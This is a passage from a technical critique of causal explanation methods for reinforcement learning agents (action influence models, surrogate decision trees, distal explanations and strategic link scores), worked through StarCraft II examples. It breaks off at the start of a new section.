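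The paper's informal summary of Definition 4 would produce a different result. It describes taking the first and last arrows of the chain, along with the variables at both ends of each. If the first arrow is the one leaving the head node, it runs from S to B, so this version keeps B. On a longer path, the informal version would always keep an extra step after the head node that the formal definition omits. Other researchers are likely to implement the formal definition, but the informal one may be more useful for explaining actions that enable other actions.

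Yu and colleagues give an example in which a minimally complete explanation omits information a listener may need. Their agent plays a smaller StarCraft II game in which it earns a reward of 1 for each new marine. The complete explanation for building supply depots lists the changes in order: depots rise from 7 to 11 immediately, barracks rise from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three, and marines rise from 0 to 6 after four. The minimally complete version includes only the rise in marines and the resulting reward of 6. Someone who does not know that barracks produce marines could not tell from this version how building depots led to more marines.

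Restoring the intermediate steps does not always improve an explanation, though. The complete explanation presents the new barracks as a consequence of building depots, but the agent already had seven depots and the game requires only one, so it could have built the barracks anyway. The causal link from depots to barracks holds in general but was probably irrelevant at that moment. A better selection method would test whether each intermediate step would still have happened without the action.

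Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that the right length for an explanation depends on what the listener knows, and suggest that the listener's knowledge could guide the choice of intermediate steps. They leave the listener out of the published method, but in the earlier version they assumed that the listener did not know the causal model. This assumption fits badly with Definition 4, because such a listener is least able to fill in a missing step. An experienced player could easily fill it in, but would already know that the goal is to destroy the enemy.

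Participants in the StarCraft II study rated these explanations as more complete than those of a competing method. But the ratings are weak evidence about the effect of leaving out steps, because the "why" answers had no intermediate steps to leave out and participants also saw the relevant part of the graph beside the text.

The formal theory behind the method takes the listener into account. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation includes a set K of situations that the listener considers possible, and a fact counts as an explanation only if the listener was unsure whether it was true. Miller's contrastive definition keeps this requirement. Madumal and colleagues summarise an explanation as the causes that the listener does not already know, but their own definition leaves out K.

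Putting K back would not be simple, because McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits problems from Halpern and Pearl's original one. In the forest-fire example, if the listener considers every combination of lightning and match possible, the original definition gives no explanation of the fire. It requires the fire to happen in every situation the listener considers possible. Halpern's later definition allows either lightning or the match as an explanation, as most people would. McAreavey and Liu use this definition and a third, by Borner, to build two improved versions of Miller's.

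All these versions take a causal model as given and represent the listener's uncertainty as uncertainty about the facts. Someone new to StarCraft II can see on the screen that the agent has one depot and 22 soldiers, but does not know that depots limit the size of an army. To help them, the software would need a record of which arrows they already understand, so that it could include the ones they do not. In a simpler adjustment by Yu and colleagues, the listener chooses the rewards they are interested in, and the software shows only the paths that lead to them. This shortens an explanation when an action affects many rewards, all of which Definition 4 would keep.

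## Checking the explanation against the agent's own choices

An action influence model can give a plausible explanation for behaviour that makes no sense. For example, a hypothetical StarCraft II agent might have a software fault that makes it repeat its first action forever. It started by building a supply depot, so it now has 30 depots, no barracks and no soldiers. If a user asks why it has just built another, the model follows the usual chain from depots to rewards and produces the same explanation it would for a competent agent: building a depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots and soldiers, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

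The software cannot detect the fault because it uses only the graph, the current state and the name of the action, not the agent's policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so they can justify an action but not show why the agent chose it. For the faulty agent, even the justification fails, since a thirty-first depot is useless without a barracks.

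### Models of the environment and models of the policy

An environment model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, s′ = f(s, a). A policy model predicts the agent's action from the state, a = g(s). We can fit both to the same replay buffer, but they have different uses. A user can learn what would follow from building a barracks from the environment model, and what the agent will do from the policy model. If the policy model is simple enough to read, the user can also see which features of the situation the agent's choice seems to depend on.

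Researchers still use models of the environment to explain why an agent acts as it does. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, aims to explain why an agent takes particular actions. Its method learns a model of the environment and scores each state variable by the average of |∂s′/∂s_i|, which is how much the next state changes when that variable changes slightly. The policy does not appear in this formula, so a variable can score highly even if the agent ignores it. These scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did, but stable scores can still describe only the environment.

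Yu and colleagues train the agent on experience simulated by the same causal model that later explains its actions. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This should help, because the agent has learned from the consequences the model predicts. But the policy is a separate neural network that does not use the causal model when it acts, so it may still have learned to respond to something else. The argument also doesn't cover their continuous LunarLander example, in which they fitted the causal model to an agent they had already trained.

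The equations in the original action influence model also contain some information about the agent's policy, not only about the environment. The equation for depots, for example, estimates how many depots the agent typically has after building one, which depends on the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game. This information about the policy may be why the equations can predict the agent's actions at all.

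### Predicting the next action from the equations

In 2019, Madumal and colleagues tested the fitted equations by using them to predict what the agent would do next. They assumed that a model too inaccurate for this would be of no use to a person. The procedure works as follows:

1. Put the values of the current state into every structural equation.
2. For each equation, take the absolute difference between the predicted value and the variable's current value.
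3. Find the equation with the largest difference, and predict the action it belongs to.

The reasoning is that the agent tries to follow the best policy, so it will take whichever action makes the biggest correction. The table shows the procedure applied to the published example state, using the invented equations from the previous section and invented predictions for "attack".

| Action | Variable | Current value | Predicted value | Difference |
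|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | S | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Build barracks | B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Train marine | A_n | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Attack | D_u | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Attack | D_b | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The largest difference is 4, so the procedure predicts "train marine", but in the published example the agent built a depot. The agent already has four more soldiers than the equation predicts, and because the procedure uses the absolute difference, this surplus counts in favour of training more. If only shortfalls counted, the prediction would be correct. The procedure also favours variables with large values, such as soldiers, as did the discarded rule for choosing among explanations.

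The next table gives the average accuracy of each kind of regression over 100 episodes after training, in StarCraft II and five standard problems from OpenAI Gym.

| Domain | Task | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | Rock an underpowered car up a hill | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
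| Taxi | Collect and deliver a passenger on a grid | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on a pad | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | Make a two-legged robot walk | 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| StarCraft II | Destroy the enemy | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The decision trees in this table are regression trees that predict the values of variables. A different tree later imitates the agent.

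Random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but only one time in six in Taxi, so 74.2% in Taxi is a better result than it looks. Always guessing the agent's most common action would be a stricter baseline, but the published results do not include it. If, for example, the StarCraft II agent attacked in 90% of its steps, that guess would be right 90% of the time, and the equations would add less than five percentage points.

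The BipedalWalker figure is harder to interpret because the "4" in its row counts motors, not four separate actions, and each motor can apply any force within a range. Madumal and colleagues said the accuracy was low because their model could not handle these continuous actions accurately.

Even a high score is weak evidence about the answers to "why" questions, because the software generates those answers from the graph and the current values without using the equations. The answers would be identical whether the equations predicted 57% of the agent's actions or 95%. A low score is also hard to diagnose, because the equations may be wrong, or they may be right and the agent doesn't always make the largest correction.

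In 2019, the researchers concluded from these figures that the model did "a reasonable job" of prediction. A year later, in *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the same researchers called the results poor and gave this as their reason for replacing the equations (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020). The later version of that paper, *Distal Explanations*, gives the environment problem as the reason instead. *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, a review by Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), repeats the earlier reason. The later reason is more fundamental, because even equations that predicted every effect perfectly would not show what the agent was responding to.

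### A decision tree that imitates the agent

The replacement is a surrogate policy, a simple model trained to imitate the agent. During the agent's training, the software saves each state together with the action the agent took in it. It then trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has more than five soldiers, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf with a predicted action. If the agent's policy is already a decision tree, the software can use that tree instead.

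An unrestricted tree could ask dozens of questions before reaching an action, which would overwhelm a listener. *Distal Explanations* therefore limits the number of leaves to the number of actions. StarCraft II has four actions, so the tree has four leaves and three questions. Its published thresholds, read together with the worked examples, give these rules:

- With five soldiers or fewer and two barracks or fewer, build a barracks.
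- With five soldiers or fewer and more than two barracks, build a supply depot.
- With six to 18 soldiers, train a marine.
- With more than 18 soldiers, attack.

The variables on the path to an action are its decision nodes. For "build supply depot", they are the number of soldiers and the number of barracks.

Krajna and colleagues classify this method as intrinsic, which would mean that the model choosing the actions is itself interpretable. But the method explains the agent through a simplified surrogate, the tree, which makes it post-hoc by their own definition. The agent never uses the tree, so when the tree's predictions differ from the agent's choices, an accurate description of the tree is wrong about the agent.

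### Keeping only what lies on the causal chain

The tree could answer "why" questions by itself, but *Distal Explanations* combines it with the causal graph to remove variables that are not "causally relevant" to the action. Definition 5.1 describes the new minimally complete explanation as a pair

(R = r, N = n), where N = (X_a = x_a) ∩ (X_d = x_d)

R contains the reward variables, as before. X_a contains the intermediate nodes on the action's causal chain and X_d contains the decision nodes, both with their current values. The explanation therefore includes the goal and any variable on both the path through the tree and the causal chain.

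For "why build a supply depot?", the decision nodes are soldiers (A_n) and barracks (B). The causal chain is S → A_n → [D_u, D_b], so its only intermediate node is A_n. Only A_n is in both sets, so the filter removes B. The paper's main text mistakenly lists B as the remaining variable, but its worked example correctly keeps A_n. With the tree alone, the answer is that the agent has four soldiers and one barracks. After filtering, the answer is that the agent has four soldiers and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

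The example contains another mistake. According to the tree, an agent with four soldiers and one barracks should build a barracks, because the rule for a depot requires more than two barracks. The software has no procedure for cases where the tree and the agent disagree. It can still find the leaf for the agent's action and list the variables on the path, but at least one condition on that path is false. It would be safer to give no explanation, or to warn the user that the tree predicted a different action.

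The filter also removes the most useful part of the answer, which is the number of barracks. The tree's rules for a depot and a barracks both require five soldiers or fewer, so the number of soldiers cannot explain why the agent built one and not the other, but the number of barracks can. The next table shows the filter's effect on all four rules. It covers two readings of Definition 5.1, because the definition refers to intermediate nodes, which should exclude the head node (the variable that the action changes first), but some of the paper's examples seem to include it.

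| Action | Variables in the tree's rule | Kept if the head node is excluded | Kept if the head node is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build barracks | A_n, B | A_n | A_n, B |
| Build supply depot | A_n, B | A_n | A_n |
| Train marine | A_n | None | A_n |
| Attack | A_n | None | None |

On the strict reading, the software gives the same reason for building a barracks as for building a depot, and no reason beyond the goal for the other two actions. Including the head node improves the explanations for barracks and marines, but not for "attack". The tree's reason for attacking is that the agent has more than 18 soldiers, but soldiers are a cause of the attack's success, not an effect of it, so they aren't on the chain that starts from the action.

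The filter discards such reasons because it keeps only variables that the action affects, and people often act because of things that their actions cannot affect. Suppose the coffee robot gets an umbrella whenever it is raining. A decision tree trained on its behaviour would split on whether it is raining. But an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so rain is not on the causal chain for "get umbrella", and the filter would remove it. The user could never learn that the robot took an umbrella because it was raining. *Distal Explanations* introduced the tree to find out what the agent responds to, but it then filtered the results through a model of the environment.

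A better filter could keep every variable in the tree's rule and use the graph only to add the purpose of the action. The answer for the depot would then be that the agent has few soldiers and already has enough barracks, and that more depots will allow it to have a larger army. This filter would also keep any irrelevant variable that the tree included by accident, but the whole tree has only three questions, so that seems a smaller risk than losing the reason for the choice.

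### Moving a threshold to answer "why not"

The tree also gives a new way to answer "why not" questions. The software looks for a small change to the state that would lead the tree to predict a different action. In the published example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. Suppose it has four soldiers. The procedure is:

1. Follow the tree to "build supply depot". The conditions on the path are A_n ≤ 5 and B > 2.
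2. Start with the condition nearest the leaf, B > 2. Move its threshold by 0.01, from 2 to 1.99, and use 1.99 as the number of barracks in the state.
3. Run the tree on the changed state. Since 1.99 is not more than 2, the tree now predicts "build barracks".
4. Collect the decision nodes on the new path, which are still A_n and B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other condition, starting again from the original state.
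6. Keep the collected variables that lie on the causal chain of the rejected action, and contrast their actual and changed values.

The explanation contrasts three barracks with 1.99 and adds the goal. Barracks come in whole numbers, so a usable version would round 1.99 to two and tell the user that the agent would have built a barracks if it had only two. The step of 0.01 is unnecessary here because exactly two barracks already satisfies the rule for building another.

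This is still a much better answer than the one from 2019, in which the agent built a depot to have more depots. The new answer gives a condition under which the tree would have chosen a barracks, and it includes the fact that the agent already had enough barracks.

However, the formal definition does not produce it. Definition 5.2 intersects the variables collected from the tree, X_c, with the intermediate nodes of the rejected action's causal chain, X_b:

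X_con = (X_b = x_b) ∩ (X_c = x_c)

The chain for "build barracks" is B → A_n → [D_u, D_b]. Excluding the head node gives A_n, and including it gives both A_n and B. The published answer contains only B, which we can get by including the head node and then dropping any variable whose value did not change, so the definition needs that extra condition.

A more serious problem is that the search for changed states ignores the rejected action. It changes each condition on the path of the actual action and collects the results. Suppose the user asks "why not attack?" in the same state. Changing the number of barracks to 1.99 leads to "build barracks", and changing the number of soldiers to 5.01 leads to "train marine". Neither change leads to an attack, which would need more than 18 soldiers. The final intersection is then empty, because the causal chain for "attack" has no intermediate nodes,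 and the user learns only the goal.

The software could find the right answer in the existing tree by working back from the leaf for "attack" to the root, which would give the condition A_n > 18. It could then compare this condition with the current state and report that the agent has four soldiers and would attack with 19. The same method would work when two or more variables have to change together, which the published search cannot handle because it changes one variable at a time.

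### How well the tree predicts the agent

*Distal Explanations* reports accuracies for two trees, one restricted and one grown until every leaf contained examples of only one action. The table compares these accuracies with that of the best of the three regression methods in each domain.

| Domain | Best structural equations | Restricted tree | Unrestricted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.83% | 97.10% |
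| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.66% | 86.75% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.44% | 86.19% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.82% | 72.91% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 67.99% | 69.28% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.36% | 86.04% |

The restricted tree predicted the agent better than the equations in every domain, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. Some improvement was to be expected, since only the tree learned to predict actions. Trees can do better on LunarLander than they did in these 2020 results. An ordinary decision tree reached 85.1% on a different LunarLander agent in 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

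CartPole has two actions, so the restricted tree has two leaves and only one test, on one variable, yet it predicted almost 97% of the agent's choices. (This assumes that the experiments used the limit on leaves given in the definition. The evaluation describes the tree as "depth limited", which could allow a few more tests.) In BipedalWalker, the tree's three tests can cover at most three of the 14 state variables, and its predictions were wrong about a third of the time. Explanations based on it would often describe a choice that the agent did not make.

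The strangest figure is the unrestricted tree's 86.04% in StarCraft II. That tree scored 11 points below the restricted tree and below all three kinds of structural equation, although it had far more freedom to fit the data. *Distal Explanations* gives no reason for the drop and concludes only that larger trees bring little benefit.

Overfitting is the most likely cause. The tree learned from records made during training, when the agent was still exploring and changing its policy, but was tested on episodes from after training. A tree that must separate every recorded action will memorise early mistakes and random choices along with the final strategy, whereas a tree with four leaves is too small to do this. But the other agents also explored during training, and their unrestricted trees lost no more than two points or gained, so something about the StarCraft II data must have made the problem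 worse. The accuracy of both trees on their own training records would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

### What one rule for each action leaves out

If a tree has four leaves and predicts all four actions, each action has exactly one leaf and therefore one rule. But players build their first supply depot to unlock barracks and later ones to make room for a larger army. A tree with one leaf for depots covers both situations with the same conditions, and an explanation based on it will give the same reason each time.

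The limit on leaves does not guarantee that every action gets a rule. A standard training algorithm adds whichever question most improves the tree's predictions, so it may use two leaves for a common action and none for a rare one. The tree would then have no path for explaining the rare action, which is often the one that a user finds surprising.

The published StarCraft II tree has a larger gap that its accuracy does not show. When the agent has five soldiers or fewer, the tree predicts only "build barracks" or "build supply depot". A standard match begins with no soldiers, so an agent that followed the tree would build three barracks, then keep building supply depots and never train a marine. The real agent evidently does train marines, so the tree must mispredict at least six of the agent's actions before it has six soldiers.

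These errors can occur even with an accuracy of 97.36%, which allows about 26 mistakes in every 1,000 actions. The few actions that start an army matter more than hundreds of later attacks, but average accuracy weights every action equally. Measuring accuracy separately for each action or stage of a match would have revealed the errors. Letting the tree play the game would have revealed them too, since a surrogate that imitates a winning agent should win occasionally.

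The tree also does not match the 2019 paper's main example, in which an agent with 22 soldiers and two barracks builds a supply depot. The tree predicts an attack when the agent has more than 18 soldiers. The two papers may describe different trained agents, or the numbers in the example may be only illustrative.

### Testing the agent itself

Even a tree that predicted every action correctly might give the wrong reasons. Suppose the agent decides when to attack by how long the match has lasted. Its army grows steadily, so a tree without access to the clock could predict the attacks almost as well from the number of soldiers. The explanation would then be that the agent attacks because it has more than 18 soldiers. Zhang and colleagues describe their own causal models as surrogates for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning. *Distal Explanations* goes further and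 proposes to extract the reasons for the agent's choices from a surrogate.

We could test the explanation directly by changing the agent's input. The tree implies that an agent with four soldiers and three barracks would have built another barracks if it had only two. To check this, we could change the number of barracks in the recorded state from three to two, give that state to the trained agent and see which action it chooses. Repeating this for many states would measure how often the "why not" answers are true of the agent, which the accuracy figures don't. The early version of the paper announces an evaluation of counterfactuals as well as predictions, but its table of results covers only predictions.

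The changed states would have to be realistic. If the agent also receives a picture of the map, the picture would still show three barracks, and the agent might react to the contradiction. For a variable like the number of barracks, the experimenter could avoid this by removing a building in the game and letting the agent continue from there. The faulty agent with 30 depots would fail this test immediately, because it would build another depot whatever the experimenter changed.

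## Explaining an action by the later action it makes possible

A StarCraft II player usually builds a first barracks to train soldiers. The causal chain and the surrogate tree cannot give this reason, because the chain lists only variables and the tree gives only the agent's conditions for acting. *Distal Explanations* therefore adds a later action to the answer: the agent builds a barracks so that it can train marines, which it needs to destroy the enemy.

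### Opportunity chains

This answer follows the pattern of an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues identified it as one of five kinds of causal chain, which Miller describes with examples.

| Kind of chain | How the events are related | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A and B together cause C, in either order | Two people win if both their coins land heads, whoever flips first |
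| Coincidental | A causes B this time, but not in general | A cigarette starts a house fire |
| Unfolding | A causes B, and B causes C | Pressing a switch sends current to a light, which comes on |
| Opportunity | A enables B, and B causes C | Installing a switch allows someone to press it, which turns on the light |
| Pre-emptive | B causes C, which A would otherwise have caused | A remote control would have unlocked the car, but someone had already used the key |

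Unfolding and opportunity chains look the same when drawn as arrows. In an unfolding chain, each event leads to the next without further help, as when pressing a switch makes current flow. Installing a switch begins an opportunity chain, because nothing happens until someone presses it. The chain from barracks to soldiers to destroyed units is also an opportunity chain, since the agent must still train the soldiers and attack with them. Explanations from the original method leave out "train marine" and "attack", so they read as if a barracks led to victory by itself.

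The word "distal" can cause confusion here, because psychologists use it for the earlier event. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) calls the more recent cause proximal and the less recent one distal, so in "A enables B and B causes C", the distal cause is A. Madumal and colleagues call B distal, because it is in the future, distant from the agent's present action.

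The difference is substantive because Hilton, McClure and Sutton's experiments on distal causes studied how people explain an outcome, C, that has already happened. Their participants tended to prefer the recent cause when the whole chain was physical, but traced the outcome back to the earlier cause when that cause was a human action. Someone who asks why the agent built a barracks is asking about A, when B and C have not happened yet.

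The theory of everyday explanation in *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (Böhm and Pfister, 2015) fits the agent's case better. It proposes that people explain actions by goals, and goals by higher-order goals or by temporary states such as emotions. Here, the agent builds a barracks with the goal of training soldiers, and its higher-order goal is to destroy the enemy. The original explanations included only the higher-order goal.

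### What 30 people wrote about the agent

Madumal and colleagues studied whether people use opportunity chains when they talk about artificial agents. Thirty participants watched reinforcement learning agents play StarCraft II. Each participant received one of three kinds of information about the agent's actions: a description of what was on the screen with no explanation, an explanation from an older method that relates actions to states, or a causal explanation from an action influence model. Participants then watched new behaviour and explained it in their own words. Over eight rounds, they wrote 240 explanations.

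The researchers coded the texts for nine themes. Participants referred most often to the agent's actions and features. The third most frequent code was "temporal", which covered references to the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Many also mentioned the agent's objective, and even some participants who had received no explanation used causal language.

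The last result is useful because it means people did not simply copy the style of the explanations they had read. The result about future actions is less reliable, because participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page before they wrote their explanation, which probably prompted them to mention that action. The early version of the paper also overstates the finding when it says that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action, since two other codes were more common.

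The code also covers more than the concept it is meant to support. For example, "It will attack soon" refers to a future action but does not describe one action as enabling another. The researchers give a good example of an enabling relationship but do not report how many of the texts contained one. Many actions in StarCraft II have prerequisites, so people describing the game may mention them more often than people describing an agent that balances a pole.

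Even a perfect count would show how people explain an agent, not what they want to be told. These can differ because people writing about a video they have just watched can leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and a listener who does not know the game may need that information. *Intentional policy graphs*, a 2026 paper on explaining agents through their intentions, argues that sequences are more informative to people than isolated choices. In its example, a cook boils water, cooks pasta and adds sauce, and each step makes more sense in view of the next. That is a reasonable argument for mentioning later actions, but the direct test is to tell only some listeners the later action and compare them with the rest. The 90-person experiment came closer to doing this.

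### Predicting the later action

Madumal and colleagues define the distal action as the one "that depends the most on the execution of the current action". A model-free agent has no list of each action's preconditions, so they approximate the distal action by predicting it from the agent's past behaviour.

The predictor is a recurrent neural network, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary from each item to the next. It is small, with a single hidden layer of 10 units. The software trains it in batches of 100 on the same stored states and actions that it uses for the tree. Each training sequence is a trace of state-action pairs that ends in one of the last actions of a causal chain. In StarCraft II, every chain ends in "attack", so a short trace might be:

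build supply depot, build barracks, train marine, train marine, attack

After reading a sequence, the network outputs a distal action and the total reward it expects from that action.

The paper is inconsistent about which action in the trace the network should predict. For a question about "build barracks", the text gives the correct answer as the next action on the causal chain, "train marine". In the accompanying formula, however, the network reads up to the last action of the chain and predicts the action after that, which would be whatever the agent does once it has attacked. A third possibility is that the network should always predict the end of the chain, but in StarCraft II that would be "attack" every time, so no network would be needed. Only the first reading gives the network something sensible to learn.

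Definition 5.3 then combines the prediction with the rest of the explanation. A minimally complete distal explanation is a tuple

(R = r, X_con = x_con, a_d), where a_d ∈ A ∩ A_c

R contains the reward variables, and X_con contains the variables that the "why not" method contrasts. The distal action is a_d. A is the set of all the agent's actions, and A_c is the set of actions on the causal chain of the current action. Every action in A_c is also in A, so their intersection is A_c, and the condition is that a_d lies on the chain. If it does, the software adds it to the explanation. The same step works for "why" questions. The definition doesn't use the expected reward, which the network also outputs.

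In the StarCraft II graph, the filter allows the following later actions.

| Current action | Later actions on its chain |
|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Train marine, attack |
| Build barracks | Train marine, attack |
| Train marine | Attack |
| Attack | None |

The chain of "train marine" also contains "train marine", as the label on its first arrow. Agents often train several marines in a row, so the network may well predict another "train marine", which the definition as written would accept. The explanation would then be circular, saying that the agent trained a marine so that it could train a marine. To prevent this, the definition has to exclude the current action.

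The missing arrow from depots to barracks is more harmful because a first depot that makes a barracks possible is the clearest opportunity chain in the opening of a match. Even if the network learns the pattern perfectly and predicts "build barracks" after the first depot, the filter discards this correct answer because the action is not on the chain for depots. The step that Madumal and colleagues added to capture enabling actions therefore cannot capture this one until someone corrects the graph.

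The published results don't include the recurrent network's accuracy, so readers can't tell how often the agent went on to take the later action given in an explanation.

### Training a marine to enable an attack

In the published example, the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it did not build a barracks. The derivation contrasts the agent's 10 soldiers with a counterfactual value of 5, and the network predicts "attack" as the later action. The resulting explanation is that the number of soldiers is below "the optimal number 18", so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack, which serves the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

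The 5 in the derivation has become an 18 in the sentence. Both numbers come from the surrogate tree, which predicts "train marine" when the agent has more than five soldiers and at most 18. Moving each of these thresholds in turn gives two different results:

| Soldiers in the changed state | What the tree predicts |
|---|---|
| 5 | Build barracks, if the agent has two or fewer |
| 18.01 | Attack |

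The first row answers the user's question, because it gives a condition under which the agent would have built a barracks. The second answers "why not attack?", which the user did not ask. The derivation uses the first row, but the sentence uses the second.

Calling 18 "optimal" is also a mistake, because the method doesn't show that an army of 18 is better than one of 25. Eighteen is the largest number of soldiers at which the tree still predicts more training. An explanation that followed from the tree would be: "The agent has 10 soldiers. With five or fewer, and no more than two barracks, it would have built a barracks. It is training marines because it attacks once it has at least 19." Here the lower threshold explains why the agent isn't building a barracks, and the higher one gives a better reason for training marines than the published explanation does.

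### Does the present action enable the later one?

The template uses the word "enable" for several different relations between an action and a later one. The agent cannot train any marines without a first barracks, whereas a third only speeds up training. An agent with 10 soldiers can already attack, so training an eleventh only brings its army closer to the size at which it usually chooses to attack.

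Neither part of the method can distinguish an action that makes a later one possible from an action that only precedes it. The network learns which actions tend to follow which. The graph encodes the claim that one action helps another, but that claim is the same for the first barracks and the tenth. Imagine an agent that attacks every 20 steps, regardless of the size of its army. A network trained on its records could predict the attacks very well, and "attack" lies on the chains of the other three actions. The software could therefore explain a depot, a barracks or a marine by the attack it supposedly enabled, although the agent would have attacked at the same moment without any of them.

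Unlike the graph alone, the network adds some information about the agent. For example, the faulty agent that only builds supply depots never attacks, so its records contain no complete trace for the network to learn from, and the software would have no basis for adding a later action.

We could test enablement directly in the game by returning to the moment before the agent built the barracks, skipping that action, and checking whether "train marine" was still available a little later. It would still be available if the agent already had two other barracks, but not if this was its first. To test the effect of training a marine, we would have to compare how well attacks went with and without it, over many repetitions because one soldier in 11 makes a small difference.

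Reporting how reliably the later action follows would also help. *Explanations in Causal Chains* (Nagel and Stephan, 2016) describes two experiments in which people saw A cause B and B cause C in one example of an unfamiliar kind of thing. By default, they judged A to be crucial for C. When they later learned that A did not lead to C in other examples of the same kind, they considered A a weaker explanation of C, even in the first example. The experiments concerned past causes, but users might well react the same way if an agent says it is building a barracks "to enable" training, then builds one in the next match without training anyone.

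### Taking the later action away

If the agent really builds a barracks for the sake of a later action, it should lose interest in the barracks when that action is no longer available. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measurement. A decision is a pair of a state and an action. They call the earlier one the set-up decision, (s, a), and the later one the pay-off decision, (s₂, a₂). The strategic link score between them is

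score = π(a | s) − π_without(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s under its normal policy, and π_without is the policy that the same planning procedure would produce if a₂ were unavailable in s₂. A score of 1 means that the agent always takes the earlier action but would never take it if the later one were unavailable. A score of 0 means that removing the later action doesn't change the probability of the earlier one.

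Their smallest example has two states, two actions and two alternative sets of rewards. The agent starts in S₁ and acts twice. In S₁, action A₁ keeps it there and A₂ moves it to S₂.

| Decision | Reward under α | Reward under β |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ in S₁ | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ in S₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A₁ in S₂ | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ in S₂ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under both sets of rewards, the best policy is to take A₂ twice, for a total of 3. Now suppose that A₂ is not available in S₂. Under α, moving to S₂ would bring only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while staying in S₁ and taking A₁ twice brings 2. The agent stays, the probability of A₂ in S₁ falls from 1 to 0, and the score is 1. Under β, moving still brings 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 against 2 for staying, so the agent moves anyway and the score is 0. (The comparison assumes that a policy has one fixed action for each state, so the agent cannot take A₁ in S₁ first and A₂ there afterwards.)

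This example shows the main weakness of predicting the distal action from records. The two agents behave identically, so their records contain the same states and actions, and a recurrent network would predict the same later action for both. Yet only the first agent moves to S₂ because of what it can do there. No amount of data on the agents' ordinary behaviour could reveal this difference, because it concerns what they would have done in other circumstances.

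To explain a whole sequence of decisions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Starting from an initial state, take the agent's most likely action at each step and record the resulting trajectory.
2. Choose a decision on the trajectory as the pay-off and forbid it, by setting its reward to minus infinity.
3. Plan again from scratch, and calculate how far the probability of each earlier decision has dropped.
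4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other decision on the trajectory.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez first tried this on small mazes in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a target. One maze has a long route and a shortcut behind a locked door, with the key slightly out of the way. The scores linked the agent's first two moves, towards the key, to its ninth move, through the door. When they blocked the door, the agent no longer fetched the key, but it still did so when they blocked an unrelated move. In a second maze, two keys opened two separate shortcuts, and the scores linked each key only to its own door. In a third, a single shortcut needed both keys, and the scores also linked the keys to each other, since either is useless alone.

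### Links between pieces of advice

The next experiment concerned recommendations, where a missed link can do harm. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez generated 100 environments, each with a line of 10 nodes, five shortcuts and five preparatory actions. Moving one node costs 1 and each preparation costs 0.1, but every preparation that a shortcut requires reduces the cost of using it by 0.2. A shortcut over three nodes that needs two preparations therefore costs 2.6, or 2.8 including the preparations, while walking costs 3. Someone who makes only one of the two preparations cannot use the shortcut and has a total cost of 3.1, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

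The simulated agent used any shortcut that was open but never prepared for one without advice. When it could pick freely among the recommendations, its worst-case performance tended to fall below that of its original policy. Presenting the advice as all or nothing removed this risk but brought large improvements only when the agent accepted many recommendations. Grouping the recommendations by their strategic links also avoided this risk, and it worked even when the agent accepted only a few.

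This experiment also shows that a strong dependence can produce a low score. Five preparations at the same node can come in any order, so a planner that has to make all of them initially gives each a probability of 0.2. Even if one preparation is pointless without another, its probability can fall only from 0.2 to 0. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore treated any score above 0.1 as a link. In StarCraft II, if an agent were equally likely to build a depot or train a marine, a score of 0.5 could mean that the depot depended entirely on a later action.

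### Measuring how far ahead drivers plan

The third experiment measured links without access to any planning procedure. In a traffic simulator, drivers could follow a shorter but slower main road or leave it at any of 10 junctions for a longer, faster highway. Traffic ran normally for the first 10,000 of 50,000 time steps. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez then closed the main road after the tenth junction and recorded where drivers turned off.

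The best response to the closure is to leave the main road at the first junction and spend as long as possible on the faster road, as a routing policy computed by reinforcement learning did. The simulated drivers mostly waited until the ninth junction, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points, so their behaviour was linked to the closed road only at short range.

At the first junction, the score was negative because more drivers chose the main road after the closure than before. Some had avoided it because of congestion, which eased when other drivers left. A negative score means that an agent had been avoiding an action because of a later action, a kind of reason the distal method cannot express.

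A later version of the work, *Strategically-Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Raedler and colleagues, 2026), adds examples from chess and from simulated healthcare and crisis negotiation.

### Applying the test to the StarCraft II agent

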